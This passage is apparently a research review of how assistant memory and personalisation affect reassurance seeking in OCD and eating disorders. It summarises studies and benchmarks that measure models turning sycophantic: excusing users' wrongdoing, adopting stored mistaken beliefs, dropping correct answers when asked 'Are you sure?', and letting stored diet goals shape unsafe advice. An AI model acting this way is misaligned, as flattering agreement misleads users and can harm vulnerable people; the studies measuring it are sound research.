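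| Behaviour | What the reply does | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive certainty | Presents an uncertain matter as certain | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Agency outsourcing | Tells the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Retention or engagement | Invites further questions or analysis | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Maladaptive belief validation | Treats the fear, guilt or anger as justified | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
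| Appropriate limitation | Admits what the model cannot know | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Encouraging autonomous appraisal | Helps the user reason without giving a verdict | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Pattern recognition | Points out the reassurance seeking itself | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Adaptive emotion regulation | Treats the anxiety as the problem and suggests ways to cope | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

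The open-weight models usually gave a confident answer and stopped. The commercial models were more careful about what they claimed but tended to keep the conversation going. If the man on the pavement asked whether his door was locked, Qwen would probably say yes, while GPT-5.4 might admit that it couldn't know and then offer to go through his morning with him. It isn't obvious which is worse for him, because the confident answer settles more of his doubt and the offer makes it easier to ask again.

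Responses also varied with the subject of the post. Models were most likely to take over when someone asked about a decision, and most likely to validate the fear when the worry was about a relationship or the person's own character. They suggested ways of coping more often when the post was about a threat to health or safety, but they still gave plenty of certainty.

Many replies mixed helpful and unhelpful behaviour. A 21-year-old with an intense fear of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease could not cause it. GPT-5.4 gave that reassurance, suggested seeing a doctor once, explained that monitoring symptoms worsens anxiety, and recommended slow breathing. It then offered to go through the frightening symptoms and help decide whether they fitted anxiety better than ALS. Nearly all of this is sensible, but the final offer invites the user to start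 seeking reassurance again.

The judge marked the first part of that reply as excessive certainty, although thinking about ALS does not cause the disease. The label is therefore a poor measure of error, but it fits the clinical theory that a true answer can feed a compulsion just as a false one can, as with the man whose door really is locked.

The label for prolonging the exchange is also broad. It was applied to a reply in which Claude declined to reassure someone that leaving a ten-year relationship was not a mistake, pointed out their need for outside validation, and then asked for their gut feeling. A therapist might well ask that too, so some of the replies behind the 69% for Claude and the 91% for GPT-5.4 are probably harmless.

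Researchers also disagree about what makes a good reply. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a scenario in which a teacher has found a lump near her collarbone and has booked a doctor's appointment. She asks for company and reassurance, and admits that reassurance helps her for "maybe twelve minutes". On a score that rewards holding back advice, GPT-4.1, which replied with warm companionship, got 9.0 and the newer GPT-5 got 4.5. Wang's scheme gives credit for steering someone towards ways of coping, which could easily count as advice. One scenario is little evidence about the two models, but a low score can evidently reflect the test designer's idea of help.

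Wang's percentages give a rough profile of four models. Each model replied only once to each post, so the study didn't test repeated requests, which is when reassurance seeking becomes a problem. No clinician had assessed the Reddit users who wrote the posts. GPT-5.4 also judged its own replies. It gave itself the highest rate of prolonging the exchange, so it didn't simply favour itself, but the human check covered only how posts were sorted, not how replies were scored. The work is careful for a bachelor thesis, and it provides a baseline in which even models that know nothing about the user usually give reassurance.

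### Adding a memory profile

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested memory built from real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a study chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for the text questions they would normally ask an assistant. Each student sent 90 questions on average, about food, coursework, code, travel and sometimes their feelings.

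The researchers then took ten disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They chose only disputes in which the forum had decided that the asker was in the wrong. In one, the asker went to a free hotel during a 17-hour delay and left a friend who had no visa in a noisy airport. In another, the asker refused to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend's family at Christmas. Most of the descriptions ended with some version of "Was I wrong?"

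Five models gave short answers to these disputes. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the asker had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student's personality in at most 20 sentences. The table shows changes in percentage points.

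| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the asker in 30% of replies without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one. The second figure is approximate because it adds to the 30% a 45-point increase estimated by a regression that also controls for the student's gender and politics.

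Surprisingly, a profile of a few sentences about a student had more effect than the whole history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect the instructions that came with the profile, which told the model to base its response on the user's personality traits. Because the model received the profile and the instructions together, this experiment cannot separate their effects. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference, which also suggests that the profile's content was not the cause.

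Some of the effect of a long history has nothing to do with the user at all. The researchers also gave the models long stretches of machine-written conversation about facts and writing tasks, with no personal information in it. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, that is about as much as a real history added. (Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts and the researchers had to leave those out.)

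A separate experiment tested whether GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 slanted their explanations of policy towards a student's politics. A conversation history made no difference on average, but explanations moved closer to the student's views when the model had inferred those views correctly. This kind of sycophancy therefore depends on the information the model has about the user, which apparently was not true of excusing bad behaviour.

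People with moral obsessions repeatedly ask questions similar to "Was I wrong?" But the forum had judged the askers in these posts to be at fault, while someone with OCD who asks whether a passing thought makes them a bad person has usually done nothing wrong. Telling them so would be accurate but could still feed the compulsion. Tests of sycophancy count undeserved agreement, so they would miss an increase in accurate reassurance.

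Newer models have superseded all five. The most recent of them was GPT-5.1, and two other 2026 studies, described below, found high rates of sycophancy with memory in its successor, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1's flat result therefore may not mean that the problem was disappearing. The two studies used different questions, so they are not retests of the same experiment.

### When personal details make a model less agreeable

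Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found more mixed results across nine models. They added a short description of one of 500 invented people to each question, instead of using stored memories. Each person had a random age, job, level of education and set of personality traits. A judge model compared the reply with one written without the description and picked the one that showed more of a given quality. If the description made no difference, the personalised reply should be picked half the time.

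On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and hedged more in 70%, but it was more accepting of the user's own view of the problem in only 27%. With personalisation, the models were more willing to say that the user was looking at the problem in the wrong way, often by pointing to a trait in the description of the user. This might be just what someone with a compulsion needs, if the model uses what it knows about them to say, for example, that the problem is their worry about the lock and that the lock is fine.

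In debates the effect reversed. When a user said "I strongly disagree with your argument", the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 73% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the different role each setting suggests. In their view, an adviser can use personal details to make a diagnosis, while a peer uses them to get along. That is plausible, but they inferred the roles from the type of question and did not vary the two separately.

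Kelley and Riedl also used 250 posts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, again choosing cases where the asker was at fault. The descriptions made replies warmer but had no consistent effect on how much blame the models assigned, which is hard to reconcile with the 45-point rise Jain and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies used different models, scoring and instructions. Unlike Jain and colleagues, Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the description. If that instruction made Gemini so forgiving, the two results are compatible.

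The two studies also disagree about irrelevant text. In a check on one model, Qwen3 235B, Kelley and Riedl found that neutral text did not affect openness in debates, but even a bare list of demographic facts did. Jain and colleagues' filler ran to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments that models process), so length alone may explain the difference.

Their last test comes closer to how a compulsion works. They wrote 250 scenarios in which a user has a long-term goal and an immediate preference that undermines it, such as avoiding injury while wanting an extreme workout. One copy of Qwen3 argued for the preference against another copy for ten rounds. The defending copy gave way more often as the rounds went on. Knowing who the user was made no significant difference, but the defending copy gave way significantly more often to arguments drawn from the user's supposed experience. In a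 compulsion, reassurance is the immediate preference and tolerating doubt is the long-term goal. A man seeking reassurance makes the same sort of argument when he writes that he once felt exactly like this and the door really was open.

### What memory systems keep and what they drop

Many developers buy memory software from companies such as Mem0, MemOS and Zep instead of building their own. The software picks out facts from a conversation, stores them, and adds them to later prompts. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Writer, claim in their study *Recalling Too Well* that these systems make sycophancy up to 25 times worse.

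Researchers wrote short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. Each memory system processed the conversation, and a model then answered a multiple-choice question for which the belief suggested a wrong answer. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions on which a model answered correctly without any context but switched to the user's wrong answer when given context.

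On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.6% of its answers when it was given the whole conversation and 40.2% when it was given Mem0's notes on it, a 25-fold increase. The ratio is so large mainly because 1.6% is so small. GPT-5.2 reached almost the same rate, 41.2%, but it started from 5.7%, so its increase was only sevenfold. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, 69.8%.

The effect was much weaker on science and medicine. GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% with the conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the three memory systems. If this carries over to obsessions, memory would have little effect on the answer to "could this symptom be ALS?" but a considerable effect on the answer to "does this thought make me a bad person?"

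Bensal and colleagues also separated the effect of the stored text from that of the instruction to use it, which Jain and colleagues could not do. On the moral questions, the rate was 31.2% when notes from the memory systems came with the usual memory prompt, and 20.0% when the same notes appeared as chat history. For the full conversation, the rate was 12.6% with a minimal prompt and 21.4% with the memory prompt. So both the notes and the instruction contribute.

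The notes do harm because they leave out much of what the assistant said. Mem0 mostly records what the user said, and its rate on moral questions hardly moved, from 43.7% to 42.1%, when the assistant in the original conversation argued against the mistaken belief. Zep keeps more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the man told an assistant that a burglary would be his fault and the assistant disagreed at length, a memory like Mem0's could record his belief without the assistant's disagreement.

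But when the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. That is encouraging for people with OCD, many of whom readily agree in a calm moment that the fear is excessive. If an assistant stored that agreement in memory, it could remind them of it later. Accurate beliefs carried over too, and often led a model to correct an answer it had first got wrong.

Replacing the notes with a short summary of both sides cut Mem0's rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, with no loss in a separate test of recall. Adding a warning that memories may be mistaken cut it only to 26.5%. The researchers conclude that the problem comes from how current systems extract memories, and that memory itself need not cause it. However, they tested products sold to developers, and the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reveal little about how their systems choose what to store.

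*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems and found larger effects on factual questions. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer that a user's past remarks suggested in 19% of cases. With memory, it did so in 32% to 43%. When it was given the full conversation instead, the rate was 33%, so the loss of the assistant's side of the conversation cannot fully explain the effect. In three of the systems, Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, about three fifths of the errors came after the system had found the relevant information, so better search alone would not have prevented most of them.

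Xiang and colleagues also had the model reconsider its answers after the prompt "Are you sure?", a question people often ask when seeking reassurance. Average performance fell by 10 to 28 points. They think the question makes memory influence the answer more. But that doesn't easily explain why performance fell especially far in tasks where the model was right to use memory. The model may instead abandon good answers under pressure. Either way, a person who keeps asking may get a different answer and then worry about both.

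Deference to the user may not need a special mechanism to explain it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats it as one case of how models routinely revise their answers based on the text in their prompt. When a reliable source in the same prompt contradicted the user, models more often agreed with the source. On this view, a stored belief influences the answer because it is in the prompt, and a better-supported note beside it could shift the answer the other way. This view also implies that training a model to ignore the user's beliefs might make it worse at using context in general.

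### How bad the failures get, and what prevents them

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, set out to find memories that a model should ignore. They represent memory in the simplest way that products use, by joining all the stored notes to the new question:

*p* = [*M* ∥ *q*]

Here *M* is the set of notes about the user, *q* is the question, ∥ means that one text follows the other, and *p* is the prompt the model receives. The prompt includes every note in *M*, even those unrelated to *q*.

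The benchmark covers two ways memory can make an answer worse. In cross-domain leakage, a note from one part of life distorts an answer about another. For example, the man might ask for help with a cover letter and get a reply that brings up his anxiety about the door. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait changes an answer that should be the same for everyone. The benchmark has 200 test cases for each problem, and 100 more in which a good answer needs the memory, so a model cannot do well by ignoring all memories.

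Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best on both, with failure rates of 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy. Two features of the experiment's design inflate these rates.

One limitation is how the cases were chosen. A search program wrote notes and questions, tried them on several models, and kept developing the ones that produced the worst replies. People then checked that the results looked realistic. Because the cases were chosen for making models fail, they can't be used to estimate how often models fail in everyday use, though Pulipaka and colleagues say the sycophancy cases approximate the real risk.

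The scoring also raises the failure rates, because each model answered three times and one bad reply was enough to fail the case. If a model gives a bad reply with probability *r*, and the three attempts are independent, it fails with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)³. A model that replied badly 26% of the time on every case would reach GPT-5.2's 59% failure rate. To reach the 97% of typical models, it would have to reply badly at least 69% of the time. Typical models therefore do poorly whether one counts failed cases or bad replies, while GPT-5.2 could be much better than its score makes it look.

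Memory seems to cause much of the failure. Sycophancy fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes, and leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when they swapped in notes from other cases. Only 17 of the sycophancy cases concern health. Those had the lowest average failure rate of any subject, though it was still 89%.

Strictly filtering the notes prevents most of these failures but also removes the benefit of memory. The researchers tried adding only notes that closely resembled the question. As they made this filter stricter, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% and leakage disappeared, but failures on the cases that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is close to having no memory at all. An automatically tuned instruction that told the model to sort notes by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact did better.

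For a compulsive user, a filter that selects notes by their resemblance to the question could also let through the wrong ones. A question about a lock is much more similar to a note about the lock and last week's reassuring answer than to a note that the user is trying to ask for reassurance less often.

### One fearful question with three memories

An invented example, not a test of any product, may help connect these results. The man on the pavement types, "Did I lock the front door this morning?" In each version, *q* is the same and only *M* changes.

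With no memory, *M* is empty, so the model has a single question from a stranger and no sign that he has asked before. It might say that it can't know whether he locked the door, or that people nearly always lock the door without remembering it. Based on Wang's results, it will probably sound more certain than it should. It is unlikely to mention reassurance seeking, because one question about a door is normal.

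Now suppose that *M* contains the note "Worries about leaving the front door unlocked. Feels better after a short, direct answer." The model could identify this as the same fear as before and reply that another answer is unlikely to settle it. But the note also records what he likes, so a model instructed to personalise may well reply, "Yes, you locked it. You always do." That reply is shorter, warmer and more convincing than anything a model without memory could offer, although the model has no evidence that he locked the door this morning.

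In the third version, *M* contains "Has OCD". This gives the model a reason to hold back reassurance, if it can work out what the diagnosis implies here, but it might only add sympathy. The label could also mislead the model. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how stored memories can go wrong, lists cases in which an assistant treats an old diagnostic impression as fixed even though the symptoms have changed, and others in which it recalls its earlier reassurance and uses it to play down a new problem. If the man writes one morning that the key turned without any resistance, the lock may be broken. A model that attributes his worry only to OCD might tell him to accept the uncertainty when he ought to go back.

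The length of the memory matters little in this example. A note that he is practising leaving without a second check would probably help him more than either the preference or the diagnosis alone. But none of the studies above compared notes of this kind, and the effect of telling an assistant about a diagnosis needs to be tested separately.

### Crossing memory with diagnosis

Part of the missing research would be easy to do. Researchers could send Wang's 360 posts to current models with no memory, with a note of the user's fear, and with a note of a diagnosis. A fourth group of prompts should include another person's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes such a condition in its design, pairing each question with no description of the user, the correct one, or one chosen to be as different as possible. If a stranger's profile increases reassurance as much as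 the user's own, the content of the memory isn't the cause. A model that isn't being tested should score the answers, and people should check a sample of its scores.

Studying replies alone can't show whether memory is riskier for people with compulsive conditions. To find out, researchers would have to vary memory among people with and without a diagnosis. For example, they could recruit adults with OCD and adults without it, then randomly give half of each group an assistant with memory on and the other half the same assistant with memory off. An interview at the start would identify people in the comparison group with undiagnosed OCD.

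The result that matters is whether memory has a different effect in the two groups. In the usual notation,

log(risk) = *a* + *bM* + *cD* + *dMD*

where *M* now stands for whether memory is on (1) or off (0), and *D* for whether the person has the diagnosis. If *d* is zero, memory multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, which is the first meaning of "risk multiplier". If *d* is above zero, it multiplies the risk of people with the diagnosis by more. In the earlier invented example, memory multiplied the risk by 1.5 for ordinary users and by 3 for vulnerable ones, so *d* is the logarithm of 2.

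A trial that counts cases of harm would have to be very large. With that example's risks of 1% and 1.5%, and 1,000 ordinary users in each half, the researchers would expect 10 cases without memory and 15 with it, and chance could easily produce that difference. They would do better to measure something that every user has to some degree, such as how many times a day they ask the same question or how soon the urge returns after an answer.

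The trial would also need to run for more than a few days, because the assistant has little stored about a user at first and habits take time to form. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates memory in mental health support, describes long-term research on AI and mental health as under-studied. A few weeks would be enough to see whether the two groups start to diverge. The assistant's maker could change the model in that time, so the researchers would need a version that stays fixed.

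## Eating disorders and assistants that keep a person's goals

A person with anorexia may value the aim of the illness as part of who she is. Clinicians call such an aim ego-syntonic. She may tell an assistant that she wants to eat less or exercise more, just as someone else might mention being vegetarian. A memory system that follows preferences then accurately records what she wants and can apply it to later meal plans, shopping lists and exercise advice.

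Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer for Whom?* that someone with an eating disorder may ask for help with food, weight or exercise without recognising that the goal is harmful. They also warn against simply refusing such questions, because most people who ask about diet are not ill, and a refusal would treat an ordinary concern as a disorder.

Goals are also harder to test than beliefs. The memory experiments described earlier mostly measured whether a stored belief or trait made a model more likely to give a bad answer. But "I want to eat clean" is neither true nor false, and a reply that serves it can be accurate and still be harmful.

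### One stored goal and three later answers

Suppose a student tells her assistant in January that she has entered a spring half-marathon, and it saves the note "Training for a half-marathon. Wants to eat clean and stay disciplined." Thousands of runners could have the same note, and it would serve most of them well. This student's eating is becoming disordered, which she has told nobody and may not have noticed herself. (The example is invented, and the replies show what could happen, not what any product does.)

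In February she asks for ideas for a week of packed lunches. Without memory, the assistant would probably suggest a mix of sandwiches, leftovers and something sweet. Because of the note, it suggests only "clean" lunches and adds that they will support her training, although she had not asked for a diet. The list happens to leave out the foods she has started to fear.

In March she asks for a shopping list for a friend's birthday dinner, and the assistant replaces the cake with fruit "to fit your goals". PersistBench tests for this kind of cross-domain leakage. Most people would find it mildly irritating, but for her the dinner may have been the only meal that month not covered by her food rules.

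Suppose a woman who exercises compulsively asks an assistant whether to skip tomorrow's run because her shin hurts. An assistant with no information about her would probably tell her to rest. But this assistant's saved notes say that she values discipline, so it suggests a gentler session that keeps her on schedule. People who exercise compulsively follow rigid rules to hold off distress, and this suggestion helps her follow one despite the pain.

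A reviewer who read any of these replies alone would probably pass it. Any harm would come from the same note biasing all three in one direction. The user could delete the note in her settings, but she has no reason to, since it is true and she approves of it. If the note had included what the goal was for and when the race would be over, it would at least have stopped applying at some point.

### Calorie trackers as a precedent

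Diet apps have stored people's goals for about twenty years. MyFitnessPal, which launched in 2005, lets users set a target, record what they eat and compare it with a daily allowance. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* illustrates a risk of such apps with an imaginary user, Elisa, who exercises compulsively and believes she must meet certain beauty ideals for others to accept her. The app helps her towards her goals just as it helps everyone else.

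Some stored goals are plainly unhealthy. *Desire to Be Underweight*, a 2017 study of a weight-loss app and its forum, found 1,261 users whose target weight would have made them underweight. Only 13 had posted about how the app affected their disordered eating. Eight said it reduced their symptoms, four said it made them worse, and one said both. The numbers are tiny, but seven of the eight who said it helped reported binge eating. A stored limit may help counter bingeing, but it reinforces the symptom in people who restrict food.

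The best-known survey of patients is Levinson, Fewell and Brosof's *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (2017). Of 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder, about 75% had used the app, and 73% of those users, more than half of all the patients, thought it had contributed to their symptoms. Users who blamed the app more also tended to restrict their eating more and worry more about their shape and weight. The survey cannot show that the app made them worse, because people who are more severely ill might use any such app more intensely or be readier to see harm in it.

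Moody, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, reviewed 27 studies of these trackers with more than 10,000 participants in total. Seven of the eight one-off surveys that compared overall levels of disordered eating found more of it among people who used trackers. The experiments did not find the same thing:

| Experiment | Who took part | What the researchers found |
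|---|---|---|
| MyFitnessPal for one month, compared with no tracking | About 200 female students in the US | No difference in disordered eating |
| MyFitnessPal for 15 weeks, compared with no self-monitoring | 250 adults in a New Zealand weight-loss programme | No difference after a year, though many dropped out and few kept to the plan |
| Fitbit for ten days, compared with no tracker | 262 female students in Australia | Less dietary restraint and less binge eating with the Fitbit |
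| MyFitnessPal for eight weeks, with no comparison group | 68 female students in the US | More tracking predicted more restraint later the same day, but not on later days |

These results are reassuring for people at low risk, but they are much weaker evidence about patients. *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which uses data from the American one-month trial, reports that the researchers excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, had scored high on a questionnaire about eating disorder symptoms, or had tracked their diet in the past year. The exclusions are understandable, because giving a calorie counter to people with anorexia to find out whether they get worse would be hard to justify. But they mean that the trial could not detect a harm that occurs only in vulnerable people.

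In the eight-week study, the link between tracking and restraint did not vary with students' initial symptoms, their perfectionism or how much they brooded about food. This counts slightly against the second meaning of "risk multiplier", in which vulnerable people's risk rises by a larger factor. But the study had only 68 students, drawn from the general population, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

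Longer studies suggest that the link between these apps and eating disorders exists at least partly because the disorders lead people to use the apps. One Canadian study in the review found that people with an eating disorder diagnosis had about five times the odds of having tracked their activity in the past year. *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, an interview study of 24 young people, found that 20 of them thought their disorder had begun before they used the apps. There is also evidence for the opposite direction. An American study that followed 1,446 young people from 2010 to 2018 found that those who used diet or activity apps as teenagers had more disordered eating as young adults.

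The researchers went back to 138 of those participants in 2022 and found that the type of app made no difference to overall disordered eating. But people who used apps to manage their weight got worse, while those who used them to eat healthily or be active did not. If this holds up in a larger group, the purpose behind a stored goal, which a note like the student's leaves out, matters more than the fact that software stores it.

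Stored records and reminders can also support treatment. Recovery Record, an app for people recovering from eating disorders, reminds patients to eat. Lindgreen, Lomborg and Clausen (2018) studied its use by 41 patients at a Danish clinic in *Patient Experiences Using a Self-Monitoring App in Eating Disorder Treatment*. Another app, which asks about hunger and fullness and does not set a limit, did no apparent harm to 45 students over four weeks, according to *A Smartphone App to Improve Intuitive Eating and Diet Quality*. Like MyFitnessPal, both apps store information about eating and send notifications, but they serve a different goal, and Recovery Record also lets clinicians see what their patients enter.

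Assistants differ from trackers in ways that could help or harm users. An assistant can bring up a user's diet target when they ask about a birthday dinner, whereas a tracker keeps it on a diet screen that the user has to open. An assistant might also notice that a user sounds frightened, which a tracker cannot do. Some trackers warn users who record very little food, but Moody and colleagues report that people commonly find ways around these warnings and that some find them motivating. An assistant could respond more tactfully than a fixed warning if it recognised the problem.

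### What fifteen specialists feared

Amy Winecoff of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation in Washington, and Kevin Klyman of Stanford University interviewed 15 specialists for 30 to 60 minutes each about what might go wrong. They report the interviews in *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025), a paper prepared for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction. Most of the interviewees were psychologists or other researchers and clinicians. The others included a dietitian, an activist, and two people who had studied online communities at the analysis company Graphika. Levinson, whose survey of MyFitnessPal users is described above, was one of the psychologists.

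Winecoff and Klyman sorted the specialists' concerns into seven categories. The last column roughly divides these by how much each depends on personalisation. Winecoff and Klyman did not rank them this way, but the specialists' comments suggest the division.

| Risk | What it covers | Part played by personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised health advice | Standard guidance on diet or exercise that is wrong for this person | Large if the system adapts to earlier requests |
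| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Practical help with clearly harmful acts | Small, since one request is enough |
| Supporting concealment | Help with keeping the illness from family or doctors | Small, though a private, familiar tone may make asking easier |
| "Thinspiration" | Images or text that hold up thinness as an ideal | Large, because images can share the user's own features |
| Negative self-beliefs | Agreeing with harsh self-judgements, or comparing and rating people | Large, because the effect can build over many exchanges |
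| Excessive focus on the body | Exercises or relaxation prompts that dwell on particular body parts | Moderate, mostly through repetition |
| Narrow views of eating disorders | Treating them as illnesses of thin, young white women | Small, though what the system knows about a user may trigger the stereotype |

The first category best fits the student with the half-marathon. Brittany Matheson, a psychologist at Stanford, told the researchers that a doughnut might be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. An assistant told only that the user wants to eat clean will get the second case wrong. Another specialist, Savannah Erwin, feared that a system that adapted to earlier inputs "might take someone down a rabbit hole of their disorder". Winecoff and Klyman connect this to memory, noting that the move from a general health question to one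 that reflects disordered eating could happen over several sessions.

Memory could also hide a warning sign. The paper reports that patients often lower their target weight as they lose weight, a pattern that would alarm a clinician who saw it. ChatGPT's memory revises its entries to keep them current. If each new target overwrites the last, the profile will only ever contain one goal, which may look reasonable by itself. Keeping the old goals with their dates would preserve the pattern, but it would also mean storing more sensitive information, a drawback that Winecoff and Klyman acknowledge when they discuss detecting slow changes.

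Users may not catch an assistant's errors themselves. In two studies covered by *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies*, people followed the limit an app gave them without question. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) reports that in a ten-day study of a chatbot for eating disorder recovery, many of the chatbot's responses were inappropriate or wrong, and none of the 26 patients questioned them. On these grounds, the commentary advises patients to avoid AI therapists and companions. But Winecoff and Klyman note that patients in the same study valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, and several specialists in their own research thought chatbots might help people recognise early symptoms.

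The specialists disagreed on some points, such as whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. Their views are also predictions, and Winecoff and Klyman did not systematically test any AI system, although they include screenshots of replies that illustrate the risks. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found that research on AI and eating disorders in adolescents was still sparse, and that most studies of AI and adolescents' mental health had measured people only once.

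### Checking one's appearance with photographs

Body dysmorphic disorder is a more concrete example of the concern about self-judgement. Zaboski and colleagues note that someone who uploads a photograph of their nose for a verdict can also ask how it compares with an ideal they have described. As with Hailey's emails, each answer applies to only one version, so a photograph taken in different light or from slightly further away raises the question again.

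Emily Hemendinger, who directs an OCD programme at the University of Colorado, warns in CU Anschutz's *What are the dangers around AI and body image* that people with an eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder could come to rely on AI for reassurance about their looks. She also expects some of the feedback to be brutal, because models learn from the internet. Either response could keep someone checking, since the relief from reassurance soon fades and criticism gives the person a new flaw to examine.

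Memory could make this worse by storing the ideal, or just a note that the user worries about their nose. If they later upload a holiday picture and ask which filter suits it, the assistant might bring up their nose. This is speculation, since researchers have not tested it. One of Winecoff and Klyman's screenshots, from November 2025, shows a related failure within a single conversation. ChatGPT first steered a user towards a broader view of body image, then returned to encouraging attention to the supposed flaw.

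### Whether models recognise the risk

Some of the specialists' concerns have since become tests. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, built 11,712 prompts by joining a context to a request:

prompt = context + request

The context is what the user reveals about themselves, the request is what they ask for, and either can be neutral or risky. "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" combines a risky context with a neutral request. PersistBench has nearly the same structure, but here the user supplies the context each time.

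A clinician on the research team rated a sample of 268 replies. She judged up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests and 68.2% of replies in risky contexts to be unsafe. None of the three models consistently refused in situations where the clinicians thought any help would be unsafe. All three were small and old by 2026 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters), so these rates are not a reliable estimate for current commercial assistants.

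Wang and colleagues tested newer open-weight models, GLM-5.2, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. They took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders and sent each one alone and with 16 invented descriptions of the user, or "bios". Another model, Claude, rated every reply in each of Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The safety score is the share of the maximum 14 points:

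safety score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₇) / 14

A reply with low risk in five categories, medium in one and high in one would score 11 out of 14, or 79%. That is about Gemma's average when it was given a bio, so a reply can score fairly well and still be high-risk in one category.

High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a bio as with one. Adding any bio raised the average score by six to eight points, and an explicit sign of an eating disorder raised it by 10 to 14. These models were therefore safer when they knew more about the user, but this does not rule out a risk from stored goals, because the bios imitated profiles from pro-anorexia communities and 70% of them openly signalled an eating disorder. The student's note contains no such signal. Wang and colleagues showed that models respond to a visible warning, and a stored goal is dangerous because it may not include one.

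Their results on body size are more relevant to that problem. Some bios gave the user's current and target body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, either both low or both high. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points lower when the figures were high, and Qwen about 25 points lower. Because the current and target figures changed together, the test cannot show which one affected the scores. Scores were also lower for men than for women, and for Black and Asian users than for white users, but these gaps were smaller, generally under five points.

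Body size is a poor guide to who has an eating disorder. Levinson told Winecoff and Klyman that people in larger bodies can have severe restrictive eating disorders, which others often fail to recognise. Sharon Maxwell, an activist, said that weight-loss advice had allowed her to go undiagnosed for 19 years. A stored weight-loss goal looks most ordinary in the profile of someone like her, so an assistant may repeat doctors' mistake of being least careful with such people.

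The test has other limits. Claude and a clinician gave the same rating in 74% of cases, and when they disagreed, Claude more often rated the risk too low, so the scores probably make the replies look somewhat safer than they were. Each model also answered only once. Wang and colleagues had piloted longer conversations with simulated users, but these drifted away from the original question.

Other benchmarks differ in how broadly they define risk. According to Winecoff and Klyman, the first AI safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons had a category for eating disorders but limited it to encouragement of intentional self-harm and excluded dieting advice. It would not have covered any of the three answers the student received. Wang and colleagues report that a newer benchmark from the company mpathic uses longer conversations written by clinicians and covers people whose symptoms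 fall short of a diagnosis. A test of stored goals would go further by saving the student's note in one conversation, asking about lunches, the dinner and the sore shin in three others, and having clinicians rate the replies as a set.

### Tessa and the limits of an earlier test

The results of even a good test apply only to the system that was tested. Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to people struggling with eating disorders. It originally followed a script, choosing from a limited set of replies written by people. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped develop Tessa and later took part in both Winecoff and Klyman's interviews and Wang and colleagues' study.

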